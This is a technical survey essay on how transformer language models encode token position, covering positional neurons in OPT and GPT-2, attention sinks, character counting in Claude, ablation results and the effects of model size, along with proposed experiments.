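Later tokens can also activate these neurons, which shows that the neurons do not respond to the position index itself. If a text repeats one word hundreds of times, attention mixes nearly identical vectors, and the result is almost the same as if the word stood alone at the start. Yona and colleagues found that the repeated words activate the same neurons as the first token. Full stops and newlines can also trigger the large values, which Sun and colleagues attribute to these tokens attending mostly to themselves in early layers.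 The neurons seem to detect a token that has received little information from other tokens, which in ordinary text is usually the first one.

Researchers disagree about how much of this depends on the BOS token. When Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS to the ninth position, the sink moved with it, and they concluded that sinks follow the token. But in the smallest Llama, the first position still attracted an attention weight of 0.59, compared with 0.92 for BOS. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports a similar test in three models, where sinks formed at both the relocated BOS token and the first position. Together with the vocabulary test, this suggests that either the BOS token or the first position is enough to produce a sink, though its strength varies between models.

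### Directions in Gemma that track position

Evidence for position signals beyond the first token comes from sparse autoencoders. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examines latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, a rotary model with gated feed-forward layers. The researchers ran 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens through the model and measured how far each residual vector pointed along each latent's direction. They computed the rank correlation ρ between this number and the token's distance from the start of the context, from the last newline and from the last full stop. A latent counted as a position latent if |ρ| exceeded 0.4.

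Latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while those that track position in the context occur throughout the model. So at least one rotary model has information about absolute position at all depths, well beyond the first few tokens. However, the threshold of 0.4 for the rank correlation is fairly low. A correlation of that size accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks, so a latent could pass even if its activation mostly follows something else and only drifts slowly over the context.

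The paragraph latents do more than count tokens since the last newline. One of them did not reset when the researchers inserted extra newlines for formatting, which suggests that it tracks real paragraph breaks.

The context latents are the closest match to positional neurons, but like other residual-stream latents, they do not show which neurons, if any, produce the signal. The study also covers only one model and explains fewer than half of the frequently active latents.

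### Counting characters in a line

Models can also compute a position unrelated to the token index. To predict the next line break in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, a model has to estimate how many characters the current line already contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the newlines from ordinary prose and reinserted them at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model reliably predicted the line breaks.

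Ten features from a separately trained network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, represent the character count. Each feature is active over a range of counts that overlaps the next feature's range, for example 35 to 55 characters and then 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count increases. When averaged by count, the model's vectors form a twisting curve, and six directions capture 95% of its variance.

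This looks a lot like the ten oscillatory neurons in OPT, which also divide a range between them, but the input here is the number of characters since the last newline rather than the token's index. Tokens at index 300 in two different texts can be 5 and 70 characters into their lines. To compute the count, the model needs the position of the last newline and the length of each token since then.

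Several attention heads share this work. Each attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over the recent text. From this pattern, the head estimates the count at an average of about four characters per token and corrects the estimate if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than usual. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

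Because the count depends on content, misleading content can disrupt it. In some records of code edits, the string "@@" marks the start of a changed section, where it makes sense to count from a point other than the newline. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. A neuron that follows the context index should react to "@@" as it would to any other string with the same number of tokens.

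Claude's architecture is not public, but T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar signals in open rotary models. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and trained linear probes to predict the count from each layer:

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe R² |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 |
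| GPT-2 family | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 (one model) |

GPT-2 does worst, although it is the only one of these models with a table of absolute positions. Even its largest version does far worse than the much smaller Pythia model. T-Tech suspects the training data is responsible. Whatever the cause, direct access to the context index evidently does not give a model a good count of characters.

### The missing survey

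No one appears to have published a repeat of the OPT survey on a model with gated feed-forward layers. Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons of 12 gated models by comparing their input and output weights. This method takes little compute because it needs no text, but for the same reason it cannot show when a neuron fires.

A repeat would need a new definition of "active", because nearly every gated neuron has a non-zero activation at every position. It could count each neuron as two, one for positive activations and one for negative, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did. It would also need a different mutual-information cut-off, because the original one would exclude the first-token neurons in Llama 2.

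Gated neurons might also produce different patterns. With the averaging clock u = 1/t, a ReLU neuron needs help from an earlier layer to pick out a range in the middle of the context. A single gated neuron can do it by computing

SiLU(u − 0.005) · (0.01 − u)

This product is positive between positions 100 and 200 and negative on both sides, because one factor changes sign at each end of the range. Llama's feed-forward layers have no biases, so the two constants would have to come from a part of the input vector that is the same for every token. If trained models do this, gated networks could have neurons that respond to a middle range of positions, even where a ReLU network would have only neurons that respond above or below a cut-off.

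The same gap exists for models that omit the encoding in some layers, such as SmolLM3 and Command R7B. Attention scores in those layers involve no rotation, but the input vectors have already passed through rotary layers and the causal mask. Shi and colleagues, who use such layers to retrieve information regardless of position, accept that the causal context can still convey position. An unencoded layer may make it easier to track position by averaging over earlier tokens, since a head there can attend evenly without having to cancel any rotation. Comparing the neurons that follow encoded and unencoded attention layers in one existing model would test this and require only activation records.

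## What happens when position signals are altered inside a model

A neuron can follow position closely without affecting the model's predictions. Its value may be tiny, later layers may not respond to it, or another neuron may cancel it out. The surveys and probes recorded activity in models running normally, so they cannot rule this out.

To find out whether a signal matters, researchers have to change it. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares ablation to knocking out a gene. In a replacement, they substitute a different value, as Ruscio and colleagues did when they swapped the BOS embedding for a random token's.

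There seems to be no published experiment of either kind on the positional neurons in OPT or GPT-2. But several teams have altered other position signals, and their results help show what such an experiment might find.

### Separating position from content

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, split each vector in the residual stream into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on the text. For each layer l and position t, they averaged the vector h over N = 32,000 texts:

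p(l, t) = (1/N) · Σₛ hₛ(l, t)

They call this average the positional vector, p, and the remainder, h − p, the semantic vector. They split the positional vector into its mean over all positions and the deviation from that mean, which they call the positional basis. Only the positional basis varies with position.

They applied this to versions of TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, that they had trained further with different position encodings and a context of 2,048 tokens. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct positional vectors. By the seventh layer, all positions did. In a version where each token could attend only to the last 512 tokens, the number of distinct vectors grew by 512 per layer, as if the information were spreading from the start of the text.

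Dong and colleagues attribute the distinct early vectors to heads attending to some tokens more than others. Suppose each token carries a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a head uses that number as both the value it copies and the token's attention score. At the first position, the head can attend to only one token, so its average output is 0. At the second, it gives more weight to the larger of two numbers, which raises the average to about 0.36. With more tokens, the average levels off at 1. It therefore changes quickly over the first few positions and very little after that.

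The method would miss the variance signal that Chi and colleagues described. That signal changes the spread of the vectors but not their average, so it would not appear in p.

### Removing the position signal at the start

To test whether later tokens depend on the first few, Dong and colleagues deleted parts of what attention heads copy from them. They then measured perplexity:

| Model | Unchanged | Everything deleted, first 4 tokens | Only positional basis deleted, first 4 tokens | Only positional basis deleted, later tokens up to 256 |
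|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, no encoding | 7.56 | >1,000 | >1,000 | 10.23 |
| TinyLlama, rotary | 6.06 | 11.98 | >1,000 | 6.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.74 | 16.27 | >1,000 | 6.60 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 217 | 7.98 |

In the rotary models, deleting everything from the first few tokens did far less damage than deleting only their positional basis, so lost position information cannot explain most of the damage in the fourth column. Later tokens attend heavily to the first token, and deleting only the positional basis leaves the mean vector in place, so the heads probably copy a large, unfamiliar vector into every later position.

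The third column is more informative. Deleting everything from the first four tokens roughly doubled the rotary TinyLlama's perplexity but raised it drastically in the version without an encoding. The perplexity of a second unencoded model, trained from scratch, rose from 11.03 to 224.74. We would expect this if unencoded models get positional information from the start of the text and rotary models have another source. However, the deletion also removes everything else those tokens provide, so it doesn't isolate position.

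### Stretching the position signal

When a text is longer than the contexts used in training, its later positional vectors are unlike any that occurred in training. Dong and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on texts twice as long as its 8,192-token context. Perplexity rose from 6.74 to over 1,000, and attention to the start of the text fell from 0.467 within the normal context to 0.005 in the last quarter of the long text. This result alone does not show that the new vectors caused the failure, because the rotations were also new to the model.

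The unencoded TinyLlama has no rotations, so Dong and colleagues could test the vectors directly. In the fourth layer, they subtracted each token's positional vector and added one from a stretched version of the normal range. With a stretch of 2, the token at position 4,000 gets roughly the vector that normally belongs to position 2,000. They left the first four tokens alone and slightly enlarged the new vectors. The table gives perplexity on PG-19, a collection of books:

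| Change | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 6,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.92 | >1,000 | >1,000 | >1,000 |
| Positional vectors stretched by 2 | 13.54 | 15.58 | – | – |
| Positional vectors stretched by 5 | 28.15 | 47.65 | 49.79 | 73.79 |

The change depends only on a token's position, and it lowers perplexity at 4,000 tokens from over 1,000 to 15.58. This is strong evidence that later layers use the position information in the residual stream. Dong and colleagues chose the layer and settings that worked best, but that could hardly account for such a large improvement.

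At 2,000 tokens, the stretch gives nearly every token the vector of a much earlier position, yet perplexity rises by only 14%. The model seems to need positional vectors of a familiar kind much more than it needs exactly the right ones.

The experiment does not show how much neurons contribute to these vectors, but the same method could. The average output of a feed-forward layer is the sum of its neurons' average activations times their values. If āᵢ(t) is neuron i's average activation at position t, and āᵢ is its average over all positions, then the neuron adds

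(āᵢ(t) − āᵢ) · vᵢ

to the positional basis. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 in the first half of the context and 0 in the second adds its value in the first half and subtracts it in the second. Adding up these terms for all positional neurons, and comparing the total with attention's contribution, would show how much of the position signal comes from them.

### Scaling a single coordinate

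Language models often use information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, traced part of this bias to individual coordinates of the residual stream.

The researchers averaged the residual vectors over 2,000 random strings and looked for coordinates that steadily rose or fell with position. They kept those that did so in more than a quarter of the layers, took the ten with the smoothest curves, and tested each on 100 practice examples. They then multiplied the best one by a factor below 1, most often 0, which removes it. They limited the change to the attention paid by the prompt's last token in the middle layers, because changing the coordinate everywhere made the models unstable.

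One test by Yu and colleagues gives direct evidence that such a coordinate affects attention. Mistral 7B had to look up one entry in a list of 50 pairs of random strings. When they subtracted 0.3 from coordinate 213 at the 26th pair, in layers 15 to 20, the model attended more to that pair than to the first one. The same change at the 36th pair had the same effect, although that pair was not the one the model had to find.

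The full method raised average accuracy by up to 9.3 percentage points when models answered questions from 20 documents, and by up to 15.2 points when they looked up an entry in a list of 140 pairs. The lookup results for three models show how much the effect varies:

| Model | Start | 25% | Middle | 75% | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, before | 98.6 | 67.0 | 62.4 | 83.4 | 100.0 | 82.3 |
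| Gemma 7B, after | 97.6 | 95.8 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| MPT 30B, before | 71.4 | 34.8 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| MPT 30B, after | 99.0 | 65.8 | 48.6 | 46.6 | 69.4 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, before | 74.2 | 39.0 | 70.4 | 84.4 | 86.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, after | 41.2 | 17.0 | 49.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 53.9 |

In Gemma, the position bias almost disappeared. Llama 2 13B got worse at every position. MPT improved by the same average amount as Gemma, but mostly at the start, so the gap between its best and worst positions grew. A better average on this task therefore doesn't always mean less position bias.

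How the coordinates are selected also matters. Without the practice examples, the method chose coordinates that, when changed, made Llama 2 7B and Gemma slightly worse at answering questions. Without the requirement that the coordinate rise or fall steadily, scores stayed the same in four of five models, probably because the search found the same coordinate. So the most useful coordinates tend to track position, but changing many of the others that do so doesn't help.

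This coordinate first appears after the first attention layer, before any feed-forward layer has run, so feed-forward neurons are not needed to create it. It then becomes stronger. In Mistral, blocking tokens 400 to 600 from attending to most earlier tokens sharply lowered the coordinate at those positions, while changing their rotary indices had little effect. The coordinate therefore comes mainly from the causal mask, though neurons could amplify it in later layers.

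### Attention heads that rewrite position

Besides its position table and positional neurons, GPT-2 has attention heads that write positional information. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, calculated how much each type of token attends to each other type on average, and looked for heads whose output departs from what these averages predict. Five of the heads they found in GPT-2 Small, four in the second layer and one in the third, write mostly positional information.

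After each head's average output for the current token type was subtracted, a linear function of the position embedding accounted for 0.61 to 0.67 of the remaining variation. A more flexible smooth function of position accounted for 0.90 to 0.99.

Three of the five heads attend mainly to BOS, whose vector is the same at every position. They can still write position information because how much they attend to BOS changes steadily through the text. In one head, the position embedding predicts this amount with an R² of 0.996. The head multiplies a fixed vector by a number that depends on position, much as a positional neuron does.

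The heads write a second copy of position elsewhere in the residual stream rather than simply amplifying the original embedding. Ten directions contain 99.8% of the variance of the position embeddings in the range tested, but only 0.2% to 18.8% of the variance in the heads' position signals. Adler and colleagues suggest that later heads can use the second copy more easily because it is less mixed with information about the token.

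To test whether the model uses the copy, they found 20 directions that contain most of it and removed them from the five heads' outputs. Loss rose by 0.0117 nats per token, or about 1.2% in perplexity. It rose by 0.028 for tokens inside numbers but only 0.002 for punctuation. Attention patterns changed most in third-layer heads. Removing the same directions from other second-layer heads raised loss by 0.0003, and removing 20 random directions from the five heads raised it by 0.0011.

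These controls are weaker than they look because both remove much less than the main intervention. The chosen directions contain 88% of the variance in the five heads' combined output, whereas 20 random directions out of 768 would typically contain about 3%. Removing the chosen directions also deletes any constant output the heads have along them. A fairer test would replace the output along these directions with its average over positions, which would remove the position signal but keep the constant output.

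The effect is also small even though the signal is strong, perhaps because GPT-2 has other sources of positional information or because predicting ordinary text rarely depends on position. One head can be essential on a different task. In *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025), removing one first-layer head from a six-layer rotary model caused its accuracy on a position-based task to collapse.

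Adler and colleagues did not test whether any feed-forward layer has a role in this process. Most of GPT-2's position neurons are in the same early layers as these heads. The neurons might strengthen the heads' signal, read it, or write a separate one.

### Ablations of neurons

Nandan and colleagues, who zeroed GPT-2 Small's universal neurons, measured the effect with the KL divergence between the original next-token probabilities P and the altered ones Q, averaged over all token positions:

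KL = Σₓ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence is zero if the ablation changes nothing. The first layer's outsized effect showed up in both the KL divergence and the loss at all three stages of training examined, but the paper gives these results only as plots. It leaves the ablation of individual families of neurons, such as position neurons, to future work.

Their comparison group is also puzzling. They report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons had little effect, but these make up about 94% of the total, so removing them should come close to deleting the feed-forward layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer, so zeroing one may remove more of the layer's output regardless of what it detects.

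Yona and colleagues came closest to ablating a positional neuron, in their work on the first-token neurons in Llama 2. They listed the neurons that add the largest vectors at BOS, set them to zero, and counted a neuron as responsible if this shrank the unusually large vectors. The vectors shrank both at BOS and at repeated words. This confirms that the neurons produce the large vectors, although they were also chosen for having this effect. But these neurons do not follow the position index, so we can infer little from this result about neurons that do.

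### The missing experiment

The ten oscillatory neurons in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter OPT model would be a good place to start. Together they cover all 2,048 positions, and the model is small enough to run cheaply. Three changes would lead to different predictions if later layers use the neurons' code:

| Change | Expected result if later layers use the code |
|---|---|
| Remove the position-dependent part of all ten activations | Loss rises more than it does for matched neurons |
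| Switch off one of the ten | Loss rises mainly at positions that only this neuron covers |
| Give each neuron its average activation from 200 positions later | Position-dependent heads behave as they normally do 200 positions later |

One could make the first change by subtracting each neuron's average activation at the current position and adding back its average over all positions. Zeroing the neurons would also remove their constant contribution. But with averaging, a neuron that is normally at 0 or 2 depending on position would sit near 1 everywhere, a state that rarely occurs in the model. The results with TinyLlama's first four tokens show how misleading such states can be, so it would be worth running both methods.

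The comparison neurons should come from the same layer and have similar activation frequencies, average activations and value vector lengths. Altering hundreds of random groups of ten would show how much the loss normally changes. A second comparison, with positional neurons outside the team, could test whether the ten matter because of how they divide up the context.

Experiments should measure loss separately at each position, because an overall average could hide an effect confined to a few ranges of positions. This would not take much data. If the change in loss varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, 1,000 texts would give a standard error of about 0.003 at each position, which is small enough to detect an effect as large as the 0.0117 that Adler and colleagues found.

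The experiment should also record attention. OPT's previous-token heads have to compare absolute positions, and they may get that position information partly from these neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found another way that neurons could affect attention. In GPT-2, some neurons control how strongly a head attends to the first token and can in effect switch the head on or off.

One could repeat the ablation while forcing later heads to keep their original attention weights, to separate effects on attention from other effects. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* calls this a pattern-preserving ablation. If the loss no longer rises, the neurons affect it by influencing where later heads attend.

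Even if ablating the positional neurons has no effect, OPT might still use them, because its position table could supply the same information. Voita and colleagues' model without position encodings has no oscillatory neurons, but ablating its cut-off neurons would show whether positional neurons matter more when a model has no position table.

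## Does reliance on absolute position fall as models grow?

The ten oscillatory neurons that together cover the whole context are in OPT's smallest model. The largest model in the survey, with 66 billion parameters, has none. Voita and colleagues inferred from differences like this that stronger models tend to "abstract away from absolute position", even though every OPT model has a table of position embeddings.

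### The pattern across OPT sizes

In the models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type, and many neurons have a single cut-off. In the larger models, the positional neurons mostly have one or both extremes and don't oscillate. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, neurons with both extremes give way to neurons with only one. This change also makes each neuron less informative, since a neuron with one extreme often leaves it unclear which range a token is in.

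Voita and colleagues plot each positional neuron as a coloured circle and give no counts, so all of these comparisons are made by eye from a figure. The absence of oscillatory neurons is fairly secure, because a missing colour is easy to see. It is harder to judge how much more common one type has become, especially between models with different numbers of layers. Voita and colleagues also don't say explicitly which group the 6.7-billion-parameter model belongs to, though the most natural reading is that it belongs with the larger ones.

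"Reliance on absolute position" could refer to how many neurons mark position, how much information about position the model's vectors contain, or how much that information affects predictions. The survey measured only the neurons. In the body of the paper, Voita and colleagues write that the pattern "hints at" a difference between small and large models. In their list of main findings, they omit this caution and describe larger models as "less focused on absolute position".

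### Fewer positional neurons or weaker ones?

A larger model could contain just as much information about position but spread it over more neurons. OPT's feed-forward layers have four neurons for every coordinate of the residual stream, so each layer has 3,072 neurons in the smallest model and 36,864 in the largest, which is as many as the smallest model has in all 12 of its layers.

Suppose a neuron fires in 40% of texts at each position in the first half of the context and in 60% at each position in the second half. It scores 0.020, below the threshold of 0.05, and guessing the half from this neuron alone would be right only 60% of the time. With 100 such neurons, about 40 would fire in the first half and about 60 in the second. Checking whether more than 50 fire would identify the half about 98% of the time, although the survey would count none of them as positional. A later layer could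 do this by adding up the neurons' outputs.

A hundred neurons make up 3.3% of a layer in the smallest model but 0.3% in the largest, so a wide layer has more room for this kind of code. The calculation assumes that the neurons vary independently from text to text. If all 100 responded to the same feature of the text, they would be no more informative than one.

The threshold could hide weak oscillations in the same way. A neuron whose activation frequency swings smoothly between 30% and 70% scores about 0.041, which is too low to pass. But a strong oscillatory neuron would pass, since one that is on at the same tenth of positions in every text and off at the rest scores 0.325. The larger models therefore lack strong oscillatory neurons, even though they have many more neurons overall.

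Voita and colleagues found that larger models have more dead neurons in their early layers, and that the remaining neurons there fire less often. Neurons that fire very rarely cannot meet the fixed threshold, so it may also exclude more neurons in larger models. A larger model could therefore have more neurons that mark the first few positions and still appear less positional.

Limited evidence from another model suggests that position information can be spread out. In the smallest Llama they tested, Ruscio and colleagues removed the residual stream direction that best predicts a token's index, and attention's dependence on absolute position fell by only 3%. However, they attribute 82% of that dependence to the causal mask, which was still in place. The 3% could therefore be about a sixth of the residual stream's contribution, which would make it weaker evidence of spreading.

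### Larger OPT models had fewer updates

Model size was not the only thing that differed between the OPT models. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, list the batch size for each model, meaning the number of tokens it processes before each update of its weights. They varied the batch size mainly for computational efficiency. According to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), which analyses checkpoints saved during OPT's training, every model trained on 300 billion tokens, 180 billion of them unique. Dividing 300 billion by the batch size gives the number of updates:

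| Parameters | Tokens per batch | Updates | Peak learning rate | Oscillatory neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.5 million | 600,000 | 0.00060 | Most common type |
| 1.3 billion | 1 million | 300,000 | 0.00020 | Most common type |
| 2.7 billion | 1 million | 300,000 | 0.00016 | Most common type |
| 6.7 billion | 2 million | 150,000 | 0.00012 | None, on the natural reading |
| 13 billion | 4 million | 75,000 | 0.00010 | None |
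| 30 billion | 4 million | 75,000 | 0.00010 | None |
| 66 billion | 2 million | 150,000 | 0.00008 | None |

The table leaves out the 350-million-parameter model, which had 600,000 updates but applies layer normalization differently. The batch sizes are rounded, so the actual numbers of updates may differ by a few percent.

Oscillatory neurons appear in every model trained for at least 300,000 updates and in none trained for 150,000 or fewer. When Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter model, they found no oscillatory neurons after 150,000 batches but did find them after 300,000. The larger OPT models may therefore lack these neurons because their training stopped too early.

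This explanation is an inference from combining the papers' results. Voita and colleagues do not compare the number of updates across model sizes, and neither the OPT paper nor the checkpoint study discusses positional neurons.

The number of updates could plausibly matter more than the number of tokens. Full training contexts contain all 2,048 positions, so each update changes every vector in the position table once, whether the batch holds about 250 contexts or 2,000. A larger batch only gives a more reliable estimate of which way to change each vector. If oscillatory neurons can form only after the table develops a smooth wave, a model with fewer updates could be at a disadvantage even when trained on the same amount of text.

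But the explanation fails if the number of tokens matters rather than the number of updates. Voita and colleagues used the standard OPT setup with a smaller dataset. If that setup included the usual batch of 0.5 million tokens, their model had processed 75 billion tokens after 150,000 batches and 150 billion after 300,000. All the OPT models processed 300 billion, which should have been enough. The experiment used a constant batch size, so it cannot separate the effect of updates from the effect of tokens.

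The learning rate also complicates the comparison. OPT's optimizer changes each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, which was also lower in the larger models. Multiplying the number of updates by the peak learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training could move a weight. By this measure, training could move a weight 48 times as far in the smallest model as in the 13-billion-parameter model.

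However, a neuron in a wider model receives more inputs, so smaller changes to each weight can have the same combined effect. Multiplying by the width of the residual stream as well adjusts for this and gives about 123,000 for both the 1.3- and 2.7-billion-parameter models and 111,000 for the 66-billion-parameter model. The values are nearly equal, yet only the two smaller models have oscillatory neurons. The largest model is therefore the hardest to explain by training length.

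Training length also does not explain why neurons with both extremes become less common between 13 and 66 billion parameters. The 66-billion-parameter model had twice as many updates as the 13-billion-parameter one. In the retrained small model, very strong positional neurons were already present after 50,000 batches, fewer than any OPT model received. This decline is better evidence for an effect of size than the earlier change, but it is also harder to judge without counts.

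A model with fewer updates is also not necessarily at an earlier stage of training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* compares how well OPT models of different sizes predict the same sets of tokens, and finds that they mostly behave alike at the same overall perplexity. A larger model reaches a given perplexity sooner, so its predictions can be further along than a smaller model's after far fewer updates. Oscillatory neurons might form on the same schedule as the predictions or a different one, and we cannot determine which from the timing in one small model trained on repeated text.

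### Shifting the position indices

A more direct test of reliance on absolute position is to change the index and see whether the model's answers get worse. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* with 11 models that have learned position tables, including five sizes of OPT. They added the same number *k* to every token's index, so with *k* = 100 a sentence normally at positions 1 to 12 would move to positions 101 to 112. The words and the distances between them stay the same, so a model that used only relative position would give the same answers.

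The researchers found that models did better when special tokens came before the sentence and the first of them kept its usual index, so they used this arrangement in all their tests. It makes the comparison fairer to the models but creates a gap of *k* positions between the first token and the rest.

The first test used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a lower perplexity. Shifting the sentences sharply lowered the scores of every model except RoBERTa, an encoder. In GPT-2, more than 70% of sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift. The 350-million-parameter OPT model was less affected by shifting than the GPT-2 model of similar size. All the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, so the test provides little evidence about the larger OPT models.

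Sinha and colleagues tested OPT models with 125 million, 350 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 30 billion parameters on six tasks, including choosing the likelier cause of an event, answering school science questions and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They gave each prompt with either no worked examples or five. Without examples, accuracy fell sharply on five of the six tasks as the shift increased. With examples, the losses were smaller but still ranged from 2% to 40%. The exception was the sentence-comparison task, where accuracy was mostly stable, although the larger models still did worse when shifted.

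Overall, the shift affected the larger models more than the smaller ones. We would expect the opposite if larger models depended less on absolute position. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model has to see words and sentences in many positions to learn relative order, and that a model with more parameters may need more data or training to do so. The OPT training figures fit this reasonably well, since the larger models had the same amount of data and fewer updates.

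As with the neuron survey, the comparison by size comes from plots rather than a table, and the results are erratic. Some prompts worked better with a shift of 1,000 than with none. On the sentence-comparison task without examples, the 30-billion-parameter model was most accurate at a shift of 300.

The size comparison also has a floor effect. Random guessing scores 50% on a task with two options, so a small model that normally scores 55% can lose only 5 percentage points before it reaches chance, while a large model that normally scores 80% can lose 30. Larger models generally start from higher accuracy, so they would lose more points even if the shift did the same kind of damage at every size. A fairer measure would be the share of its above-chance accuracy that each model loses.

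A bigger problem is that a shifted sentence contains contradictory information about position. In training, a token at index 301 has 300 earlier tokens to attend to. In the test, it may have only a few, so the position table indicates a late position while the causal mask indicates an early one. Sinha and colleagues also point to this mismatch as a likely reason the models with a causal mask did worse. RoBERTa, which held up best, has no causal mask and so avoids the mismatch.

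A large drop could therefore mean that a model depends heavily on the index, or that it is sensitive to disagreement between two sources of position information. This distinction matters for the OPT claim because a large model might compute position mainly from the causal mask and need its position table less, but still perform badly when the table conflicts with the mask. I think the shift results are evidence against a simple version of the claim, that larger models ignore absolute position. They are weaker evidence against the idea that larger models use it less precisely.

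If larger models relied less on absolute position, removing the position table should harm their performance less. The training experiments by Haviv and colleagues show no clear trend of this kind. However, all four of their model sizes are smaller than the OPT models in which oscillatory neurons disappear, and a model without a table can still compute position from the mask.

### Three sizes of Llama

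The only comparison of rotary models by size comes from Ruscio and colleagues, who measured how much absolute position adds to relative distance in predicting attention scores. They then removed the causal mask and attributed any remaining dependence on absolute position to the residual stream.

| Model | Total dependence | Remaining without the mask | Residual-stream share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.0121 | 0.0022 | 18% |
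| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.0135 | 0.0048 | 36% |

The total stays roughly constant while the model grows eightfold. The part that Ruscio and colleagues attribute to the residual stream more than doubles between 1 and 3 billion parameters and then levels off. The rest, which they attribute to the mask, falls slightly, from 0.0099 to 0.0092 and then 0.0087. They conclude that the balance between the two sources settles somewhere between 1 and 3 billion parameters.

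Three models are too few to establish a plateau. The split between the two sources is also uncertain. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the unexplained gap between the overall share and the layer-by-layer figures is larger than the reported increase from 18% to 36%. The constant total is more reliable because it does not depend on the split.

These figures do not necessarily contradict the OPT claim, even though the total does not fall and the residual-stream part rises. Voita's survey counts positional feed-forward neurons in models with a position table, while the Llama study measures attention in models without one. Larger models could have fewer positional neurons even if their attention scores depend on position as much as those of smaller models.

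The Llama measurements also mainly reflect the start of 256-token passages. OPT's oscillatory neurons, by contrast, mark ranges of positions throughout a 2,048-token context, and the regression would mostly miss this kind of signal. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average dependence shrank in longer texts, roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of length beyond 80 tokens. Models with similar totals at 256 tokens may therefore have different totals at 2,048.

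The Llama comparison also covers a limited range of sizes. In OPT, oscillatory neurons disappear somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and neurons with both extremes become less common between 13 and 66 billion. The Llama sizes span the first change but not the second. Rotary models may not have oscillatory neurons at any size, in which case these neurons couldn't disappear as the models grow.

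### What would settle the question

Existing models could resolve some of the uncertainty. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* used checkpoints of the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model from 140,000 and 160,000 updates. Researchers could run the neuron survey on these and compare the results with those for the finished 6.7-billion-parameter model, which was trained for about 150,000 updates. If the smaller model had no oscillatory neurons at that point, their absence from the larger one would be little evidence of an effect of size. If it already had them, too few updates would be a much less likely explanation for their absence from the larger model.

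A full test needs models of several sizes trained with the same batch size, data and number of updates. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes two collections that come close. In one of them, Pythia, every model trained for 143,000 updates of 2 million tokens each, with checkpoints saved throughout. However, the Pythia models use rotary encoding, and the retrained OPT model still had no oscillatory neurons after slightly more updates than Pythia's full training run. Finding none in Pythia would therefore be hard to interpret.

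The other collection consists of GPT-2 models with 117 and 345 million parameters, trained on OpenWebText for 400,000 updates of 0.5 million tokens. These models have position tables, and the collection includes several copies of each size trained with different random seeds. Comparing checkpoints at 128,000, 256,000 and 400,000 updates would show whether oscillatory neurons appear at a similar time in both sizes, and comparing seeds would show how much that timing varies by chance. But the larger model is only three times the size of the smaller one, and both are far below the size at which the OPT pattern changes.

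Testing that range would require new training runs, for example with models of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and at least three seeds each. At 0.5 million tokens per update, 300,000 updates would use 150 billion tokens. The largest model would then take about 6 × 10²¹ operations per run, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is around 4,200 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed, which a well-funded research group could afford. Repeating one size with a larger batch would help separate the effect of the number of updates from that of the number of tokens.

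Researchers should also measure the position information in whole vectors, because counting neurons alone could miss information spread across many of them. They could train a probe at each layer to predict the token's index, as Haviv and colleagues did. The largest OPT model has 9,216 coordinates in its residual stream and the smallest has 768, so a probe on the larger model might do better simply because it has more inputs. Reducing every vector to the same number of dimensions first would make the comparison fairer.

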